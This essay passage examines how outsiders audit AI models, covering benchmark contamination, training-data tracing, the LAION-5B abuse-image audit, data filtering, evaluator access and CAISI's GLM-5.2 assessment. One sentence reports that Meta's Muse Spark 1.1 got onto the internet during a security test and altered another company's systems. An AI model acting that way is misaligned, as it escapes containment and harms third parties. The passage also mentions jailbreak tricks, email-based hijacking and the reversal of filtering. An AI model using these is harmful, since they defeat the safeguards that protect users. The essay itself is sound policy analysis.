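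Researchers can have a model's weights without understanding them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that they have no reliable way to match what a model represents internally with what it says and what it then does. Anthropic's written translations of activations can contain false claims and vary with the part of the model examined, so an auditor needs to confirm them by other means.

White-box access could also make an audit look far more rigorous without making it any more reliable. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports on 60 cases, written with different kinds of evidence. The reports cited about four items each when written with evidence from outputs alone, and about ten when written with internal evidence. But when the researchers shuffled the internal evidence so that it was no longer properly relevant, the reports still cited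 nearly as much of it.

Even the experiments that compare auditing tools may mislead, because they use models with artificial faults. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two published sets of these models and found that planting a fault had often damaged the model in other ways. Some models could barely hold a normal conversation. Across 19 models from one set, a simple tool for reading activations worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

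This suggests that some studies underrate internal tools by testing them on damaged models. But Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues suspect that tests overrate the tools, because a fault planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that develops throughout a model's training. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger in a leading commercial model.

Fine-tuning is less affected by this uncertainty because the auditor doesn't have to interpret activations. The auditor trains the model on a correct example and measures whether its scores go up. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this routinely before testing for dangerous abilities, even though their team misjudged three out of five models using the same method and all the weights.

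## What can be learned only with the training data

An auditor with a model's weights can fine-tune it to find out what it can do, but this doesn't show what data the model was trained on. The third premise of the argument for public access is that measuring safety requires the training data too. How well the premise holds depends on what someone wants to know: whether a test score reflects the model's ability, whether the model is repeating text from its training data, whether that data includes illegal material, or where a dangerous ability came from.

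### Is a test score real?

Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the questions in a benchmark. One in five of the questions was also in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is then

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.

A better model that had never seen any of the questions could also score 67%, and the scores alone would not show which model had seen them. This problem is called benchmark contamination. In safety testing, a model that has learned the answers to a test of refusals will look safer than it is, while one that has learned the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge will look more dangerous than it is.

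Someone who has the training data can search it for test questions, though an exact search misses reworded ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, lists a tool that uses a strong language model to find rephrased questions, but it is expensive and only as good as that model. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web instead of the training data, assuming that if a question is online, at least one model has probably been trained on it. In its tests, a web search identified leaked questions more accurately than an exact search of public training datasets. But a web search can't show which models were trained on a question, which someone comparing two models' scores needs to know.

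Without the data, auditors have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 25 models. All three need grey-box access because they use the probabilities a model gives to each word.

- LLM Dataset Inference compares how well the model predicts the suspect questions with how well it predicts similar questions that it has never seen.
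- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for auditors who have no unseen questions. It trains a small model to write artificial ones for comparison.
- CoDeC shows the model another question from the same benchmark first. An example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material, but does little for it, or even gets in the way, if the model has already learned the material.

The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. Some of the worst results came from Olmo 2, an earlier model in Ai2's fully open family. Its developers had trained it on the practice questions of one mathematics benchmark but not on those of two others. LLM Dataset Inference indicated that the model had been trained on all three sets. That method was right in 12 of 18 trials, whereas an auditor who answered "no" every time would have been right in 15. Zarzecki and colleagues think it gave false positives because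 the practice and test questions differed slightly in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because a benchmark contains too little text to train a convincing imitator. When the imitator was trained on far more text, the method's correct answers on one set of trials rose from 12 out of 32 to 23.

Zarzecki and colleagues also tried two of the methods on open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Google's Gemma 3 looked cleaner than the rest, but nobody outside the companies can check this, even with the weights, because none of the companies has fully disclosed its training data.

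A finding of no contamination may only mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest leak that an auditor can expect to find:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.5 / (*e* × √*m*)

Here *m* is the number of questions the auditor checks, and *e* is how differently the model behaves on questions it has seen, measured in standard deviations. The formula assumes that the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real leak. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions and an *e* of 0.25, the smallest leak the auditor can reliably detect is about 31% of the questions. An auditor could easily miss the 20% leak in the example above and report that the benchmark was clean.

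If seeing a question does not affect the model's behaviour, *e* is zero and no number of questions will help. To estimate *e*, an auditor needs questions that the model is known to have seen, which an outsider rarely has for a closed model. The formula is also only approximate. In all nine settings that passed Shihab and colleagues' validity checks, the small samples chosen using the formula were unreliable.

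Later training can also hide the evidence of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on half the questions in each benchmark and then applied ten detection methods. Reinforcement learning after the models had seen the questions concealed the contamination. Most leading models now go through a lot of reinforcement learning, which makes contamination harder to detect from outside.

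*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) concludes that detection can reveal contamination but never rule it out. It recommends prevention, for example by keeping test questions private. Evaluators who write new questions and keep them unpublished can find out what a model can do without seeing its training data. This answers the third premise well, at least for evaluators with the resources to do it. But it doesn't make the scores that developers publish on public benchmarks more reliable, and each private question reaches the developer's servers the first time it is used to test a closed model.

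### Is the model repeating or generalising?

A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it can reproduce that passage, and it generalises when it applies what it learned to something new. This distinction is relevant to Biderman's question to the senators about whether a model can derive scientific facts that are not in its training data.

Ai2 has built a tool that lets people look for the source of a model's words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it compares an answer from an Olmo model with everything the model was trained on, which for the largest one was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It works like this:

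1. Ai2 prepares an index in advance by sorting every position in the training data according to the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words.
2. For each position in the answer, the software looks up the longest run of text starting there that also appears word for word in the data. Each lookup takes only about 40 steps, because every step halves the part of the index left to search.
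3. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one and keeps the most unusual, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run and puts the most relevant first.

The tool takes about four and a half seconds to process an average answer of about 450 tokens. In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words on several web pages, which the user could open and judge for reliability. In another, a model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from its final stages of training.

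A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got them from there. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The line from the mathematics problem, for example, is a standard calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which the model could have done itself. The documents also aren't always relevant. When Liu and colleagues had another AI model rate the top document for each of 98 answers, it rated 63% of those documents relevant.

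The absence of a match proves even less, because the tool only finds exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool did badly on copied code with renamed variables, since every new name interrupts the match. A model that has memorised a dangerous procedure could likewise paraphrase it without producing a match.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of how a model's moral judgements vary between languages, used the tool to trace an Olmo model's answers to its training data and found little copying. Of the copied text, 86% was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its final decisions, though the decisions are presumably the shortest part of each answer, so a small share is unsurprising. Still, the search gave the researchers good reason to doubt that the model was repeating verdicts from its training data,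 but it couldn't show where the verdicts came from.

Liu and colleagues point out that any company could offer the same service for its own model, as long as it still has the training data. Users would see only the matching passages. They would have to trust that the company had indexed all the data, but the company could make this partly checkable by publishing a digital fingerprint of the data, as in the cryptographic audits that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues developed.

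### Does the data contain illegal or harmful material?

The best-known audit of a public training dataset found images of child sexual abuse. The dataset, LAION-5B, came from LAION, a non-profit that publishes material for AI research, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It was a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with their captions and a few automatic ratings, such as how likely each image was to be sexually explicit. The list did not include the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model had to download them from the links.

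People had suspected for some time that the list included illegal material. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that in August 2022 someone flagged a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, the site that hosted a copy. One of the engineers behind the dataset responded seven months later. The AI researcher Alex Champandard later found another suspicious entry and alerted David Thiel, the chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services.

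Thiel started work in September 2023 and published the results that December. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). American law doesn't allow researchers to look for such images, so his team had to find them without viewing or downloading any. He explained how in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

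1. The team selected the entries most likely to be illegal and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
2. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material, and they weeded out the mistakes.
3. It used the confirmed cases to find hundreds of thousands of related entries in the dataset, and checked those with PhotoDNA too.
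4. It ran a program from the child-safety group Thorn to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and sent the likeliest to the Canadian centre.
5. It compared fingerprints already in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The team found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, so it could not examine some images that developers had used for training. Thiel guessed that the full total might be two to five times what the team found.

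In its announcement of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of the dataset, LAION (2024) says that it learned of the findings from journalists a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It then obtained more than 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation. It compared these, and further fingerprints from Thiel, with its own records and found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 confirmed cases. LAION removed them all, again without anyone opening a link.

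LAION says that 2,236 is an upper limit and that it refutes claims of many thousands. But the figure is an upper limit only on images that those organisations already knew about, since matching against a list of known fingerprints can't find new images. LAION is probably right, though, that many of the links had stopped working by then.

If LAION had deleted only the illegal links from its public dataset, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and got a list of those links. Thiel became so pessimistic about this that he told 404 Media the datasets should probably be scrapped. LAION therefore also deleted tens of millions of other entries, so that the illegal links were a tiny part of the difference. It published the new version in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries, for researchers who state their affiliation and agree to the conditions. It also removed links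 to children's private photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported.

None of this fixed the models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, and that some were being used to make sexual images of real children. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, that version was easy to get until the week of LAION's announcement, when the company Runway took it down.

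Supporters of open data can fairly point out that nobody could have done this audit on a secret dataset. Thiel made the same point, and said he suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. But openness also did harm, because for more than a year anyone could download a list that included links to images of abused children. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that an open dataset is hard to clean or contain when no central body holds it.

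The public's role in the discovery was also smaller than it first appears. An outsider's tip started the investigation, which is a point in favour of openness. But a scientist at Hugging Face wrote before the report came out that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images in the dataset and had found none. The investigators succeeded because they had access to fingerprint lists and to people with legal permission to check the results. Thiel thinks LAION could have filtered out every known image while building the dataset if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. An inspector with the same lists could have done that for an open or a closed developer, before anyone distributed anything.

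### Where does a dangerous ability come from?

Finding a document in the training data shows that a model could have learned from it. To show that it did, researchers have to train the model again without that document and see what changes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the clearest experiment of this kind. It tested whether a model would lack dangerous biological knowledge if the relevant documents were removed before training.

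They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training, but differed in how the team had filtered the data. The strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with dangerous biology, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training run and 9% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a small language model in the final stage to review the documents the word list had caught and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

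O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons. The questions are fairly harmless, but a model that can answer them probably also knows related, more dangerous things. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version of the test in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

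The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but their general knowledge was unaffected. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of these post-training safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

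This is much better evidence about where an ability comes from than any search could provide, because the models were otherwise alike, but it has clear limits. The models were small and couldn't hold a conversation. The filtered models could answer the questions when given a relevant passage in the prompt, so a model with web search might soon find the information it lacked. And filtering seems to work for facts but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that specialist facts come from a small number of documents, while models can learn such tendencies from almost any part of the training data.

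In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They had reason to think this would matter because GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the token-filtered model's performance on medicine. It would have needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger.

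*Bergson* (2026) presents software that estimates how much each training token contributed to a model's ability. Its developers trained one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on some of the missing biology, then ranked the tokens by estimated contribution. When they repeated the training without the top 10%, the model's error on biology questions rose about 21 times as much as when they left out a random 10%. So researchers can trace an ability to particular passages, at least across the 130 million tokens in this test, though Olmo 3's main training run used up to about 45,000 times as many.

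*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from removing viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On other proteins, the improvement was almost identical. But most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, and fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of processor time or less.

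Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues had expected the text to be the real obstacle, since the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. If so, publishing the complete source material, including the documents a developer filtered out, would give attackers what they need to reverse the filtering and so weaken a safeguard meant to make open weights safer. O'Brien's team published its models and code but withheld its filtered data, which is notable for a project partly run by EleutherAI. Someone with enough computing power could probably rebuild much of that data by running the published filter on the public web text the team started from.

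It is also unclear how far these results apply to larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It also raises the questions of whether a model could learn something dangerous from harmless documents, and how a developer could filter out offensive hacking without losing the closely related skills that defenders need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees with Tse and colleagues that researchers don't fully understand which data produce which abilities. If so, someone with all of a leading model's training data could still be unable to predict what the model can do.

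Several leading companies report that they filter dangerous material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of them explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. Someone with the weights can test whether a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, but only someone who can see the data can tell whether the filter is the reason and whether it missed anything.

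### Objections to opening the data

Publishing training data can harm people who appear in it. A dataset collected from the web is likely to include addresses, medical details and private photographs, and a search tool makes them easier to find, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about OLMoTrace. A developer could answer many questions without exposing anyone by letting outsiders check whether a passage appears in the data, or how often, but not see the surrounding document.

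Copyright gives developers another reason to keep their training data secret, since publishing it would give evidence to anyone thinking of suing. 404 Media's article mentions a group of artists who sued over Stable Diffusion, and a lawsuit in which Getty Images accused the model's maker of copying more than 12 million pictures. The legal risk explains why few companies publish their data, but it isn't a safety argument, and it is a poor reason to refuse an inspector who has agreed to keep the data confidential.

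Companies also regard their data as a trade secret, with more justification. The web pages are available to everybody, but choosing which to keep and how often to repeat them takes many expensive experiments. A competitor could copy those choices from a published dataset. It would learn much less from a random sample, and less still from a summary of the main sources. Laws in some places now require such summaries, from which the public can learn roughly what sort of material a model was trained on, but not whether a particular test question was included.

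OLMoTrace can search the data behind the largest Olmo 2 model in seconds, while a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 25,000 years to read it all. The harder problem is knowing what to search for. A random sample can reveal things no one thought to search for, but only common ones. The 1,008 confirmed images in LAION-5B were about one in every 5.8 million entries, so an inspector who examined a million random entries would have had an 84% chance of missing all of them.

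The strongest objection to publishing training data is that it can lead people to harmful material. LAION-5B contained links to abuse images, and a public collection of the documents that developers remove from training data could help people find material on biological weapons. Supervised inspection is a reasonable answer. Local police have deputised two researchers at Purdue University, who study abuse images in a secure law-enforcement building with cameras and a protected network. Few people can work under such conditions, but checking a dataset for known illegal images takes only a few people with the right lists and the legal authority to act.

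An inspector is enough to check training data for illegal material, and inspection is safer than publishing the data. An inspector is also enough to check whether a model's test score was inflated by training on the questions, as long as benchmark writers can submit their questions and get an honest answer. Finding out whether a model is repeating its training data requires broader access, because users will want to check many different answers. A public search service run by the developer would be enough for this, without releasing the whole dataset.

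Research into where models' abilities come from is the strongest reason to make training data public, because researchers need copies they can change and train on. Even so, they don't need the data behind every leading model. Hardly anyone outside the big companies could afford to retrain one, and the experiments on filtering all used much smaller models. An inspector could check whether a particular company's filter worked as described without the data being made public. But the research does require some developers, such as Ai2 and EleutherAI, to keep publishing large datasets, with the most dangerous documents held back. Work on contamination depends on this too. Zarzecki and colleagues could tell that the detection methods had failed in 134 of their trials only because developers had disclosed what the models were trained on.

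## How much access regulators and outside researchers get to closed models

An inspector could answer many questions about a closed model's training data, but only if the developer grants access. The fourth premise of the argument for public access is that developers show outsiders too little, and that outsiders depend on the developer's goodwill to keep the access they have. Governments began to change this in 2026, though most of the new laws only require companies to publish or hand over documents.

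### What evaluators get to see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of current practice. Some of them work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models for the leading companies, so they know the arrangements first-hand, but they would also gain from a bigger market for audits.

Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators have the same black-box access as any customer. A few get a model before its release, but rarely by more than a few weeks. Evaluators rarely if ever see the training data, the model's internals or even basic documents about how the company trained it. The deepest access they know of was in trials involving CAISI, AISI, METR and Apollo Research. In these trials, companies provided API access, some private documents, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training, one staff interview, and private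 assurances about particular claims, but nobody outside the companies had the weights.

Even black-box testing is difficult. Companies sometimes update a model during an evaluation, which spoils the earlier results, or switch to a weaker or compressed version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Some limit requests so tightly that thorough testing is impractical. Companies also often won't rule out training on an evaluator's questions, so even a private test may be unreliable after its first use.

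Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The AALs cover a company's safety and security practices, while Charnock and colleagues' levels, AL1 to AL3, cover access to a model.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets, on top of the level above | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with written reasoning and output probabilities; a few private documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
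| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access; parts of the training data; samples of training logs; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to every model; the training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

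They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An auditor would get the full weights and training data only at AAL-3, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. So some of the strongest supporters of independent audits would, for now, accept less than premises 2 and 3 require. They acknowledge that an auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2, they say, the auditor can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but probably not a sophisticated fraud.

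Evaluators also depend on the companies for access and sometimes for money. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation as a warning, because the US regulator had gradually delegated much of its work to the manufacturers. Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. An AI evaluator is in some ways in a weaker position than those employees, because a developer that dislikes the results can choose not to invite the evaluator back.

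### What companies tell everyone

People without inside access to a company have to rely on what it publishes. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about making, testing and distributing their main models. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Five of the biggest American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five want to avoid a conspicuously bad score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

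The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because in 2025 the researchers added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and included new companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. All the companies scored in 2024 had submitted reports about themselves, but in 2025 six did not, and the researchers had to look for the information.

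Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but stopped in 2025. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell by an average of 15.5 points between the two years. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and to what effect. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Outsiders have great difficulty measuring this overlap, as the experiments on benchmark contamination showed.

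Companies that publish their models' weights can still be secretive about how they made them. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, had transparency scores that averaged 81, but three much more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, well below the average for all 13 companies. Anyone could download those three companies' models, but the public knew less about how they were made than it did about many closed models.

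### Independent researchers

University researchers and small non-profits usually have no agreement with a developer and use the same product as everyone else. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) describes this kind of access at six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Harrington and Vermeulen wrote the report for the consultancy AWO, with support from Mozilla, and interviewed researchers in the spring of 2024.

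The first difficulty is the terms of service. Someone testing a safeguard has to try to get a harmful answer, so they look much like an attacker to the company's monitoring system. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers' enforcement procedures could get researchers' accounts suspended or closed, and that few companies had an adequate way to appeal. This supports Biderman's complaint to the Senate, although it doesn't establish how often companies suspend or close accounts. Even a few bans could do a good deal of harm to research, since researchers who fear losing their accounts may avoid the most useful tests.

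Cost is another barrier. An automated search for rare failures can take hundreds of thousands of requests, and the researcher pays for each one. Some developers offered subsidised API access, but they decided who got it. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this lets a company favour projects that suit its priorities or threaten its business less.

Most of the six companies also gave researchers too little information about which model version and filters they were using. None shared information about usage trends. Leading developers gave no access to training data, because of legal and reputational risks and for competitive reasons. The interviews are more than two years old, and some of the companies' programmes have probably improved. But in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only public access, and companies were no less secretive about their data.

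The most popular remedy for researchers' legal worries is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish anyone who tests a model in good faith and reports the results responsibly. The company can promise not to sue, not to close the researcher's account, or both. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because attackers can claim to be researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen suggest a fast-track appeal for researchers with suspended accounts, which seems a sensible compromise. They found that the protections companies already offered might not stop legal risk from discouraging research.

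Brundage and colleagues want both developers and lawmakers to provide safe harbours. These safe harbours would protect only people who follow established good practice, so a careless auditor could still be liable for harm. Computer security is an encouraging precedent, since companies routinely let outsiders attack their systems under agreed rules and pay them for the flaws they find.

Any scheme that gives researchers access to closed models has to define who counts as a researcher. The definition in EU copyright law, for example, covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main purpose is research, provided they are non-profit or have a recognised public-interest mission. Harrington and Vermeulen note that this may exclude groups that also do advocacy. It would probably also have excluded the volunteers who founded EleutherAI.

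A safe harbour makes it less risky for researchers to use the access they already have, but it doesn't give them more. Someone with a protected API account still can't examine a model's activations or search its training data. To provide that kind of access, Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a structured access programme run by an independent body, so that the developer would no longer choose who gets in. They expect this would probably take legislation.

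### What governments get by agreement

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. AISI has similar arrangements in Britain. These agreements let officials run tests that paying customers can't. In 2026 CAISI tested the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using versions whose outer filters the companies had switched off. But the models stayed on cloud services, where CAISI reached them through an API, and the refusals trained into the weights were still in place.

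Deeper and more secure access is still experimental. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and AISI on tests inside secure enclaves, where neither side sees the other's secrets. So far they have tried this only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a new federal review of advanced models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text. It works in roughly this way:

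1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, helps to develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking and of how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets this threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government.

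The order rules out reading these provisions as creating a compulsory licence. It provides for government "access to covered frontier models", which could mean anything from an API account to a copy of the weights. It doesn't mention training data.

The government has not published the detailed framework that companies are supposed to follow. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which is useful because reviewers may learn little about the finished product from an early version.

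*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the programme. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters for AISI, which relies on American companies for most of the models it tests.

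As the title of Conner's article suggests, critics doubt that the review is really voluntary. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that a company that refuses risks export controls or other retaliation. If so, the government may have considerable power to access closed models. But nobody else can judge how well it uses that power, because the tests, the threshold and the framework are secret.

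The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and secure buildings and don't take money from the developers they would assess. This would make the results more reliable, but the public still couldn't check them.

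MacCarthy mainly objects to the exclusion of open models from federal tests. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from the tests Muse Spark 1.1 would face. The usual reply is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models. That is true, but a better argument is that the federal tests measure what a model can do, and for an open model, the weeks before publication are the last chance to act on the results.

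### The open-weight comparison: GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own cloud servers and completed its assessment on 8 July. It didn't need an agreement with Z.ai, and Z.ai couldn't see the test questions, limit the number of requests or change the model in the meantime.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

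In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added well-known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work but don't state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the test. It resisted attempts to hijack it through malicious emails and documents better than other open-weight models, though automated attacks succeeded against it sooner than against closed American models.

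All this is useful, and CAISI could make nearly all of it public. But it used the weights mainly to run the model. It kept the trained refusals in place, and says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The assessment doesn't include fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, or any study of the model's internal computations. Having the weights mainly let CAISI work independently and control the test conditions, and an outsider with an API account, a large budget and permission to test could have produced much the same findings.

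Z.ai didn't publish GLM-5.2's training data, so CAISI couldn't check whether it contained test questions, which can inflate a model's scores on public tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, not far behind GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

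One explanation is that GLM-5.2 had seen the public questions, or many like them, in training. Another is that the tests measure different skills. In SWE-Bench, a model has to fix reported problems in existing software, while in PortBench it has to rewrite whole tools in another programming language. With access to the training data, CAISI could have searched for the questions and said which explanation was more likely.

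Any such contamination would also affect the headline comparison. CAISI combines a model's results on many tests into a single measure of ability, θ, by assuming that its chance of solving a task of difficulty δ is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. If a model has memorised some of the answers, the extra correct answers raise θ, the estimate of its ability. CAISI's private tests reduce this error but don't eliminate it, because the calculation also includes the public tests.

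CAISI couldn't tell whether Z.ai had filtered dangerous biology out of its model's training data. CAISI's biology test measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

The other weakness is timing. CAISI finished its evaluation three weeks after anyone could download the model, and published the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Under the framework that Axios described, the US government can see a closed model before release, but it gets complete access to an open model's weights only when everyone else does.

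### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Companies that make these models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce those duties from 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

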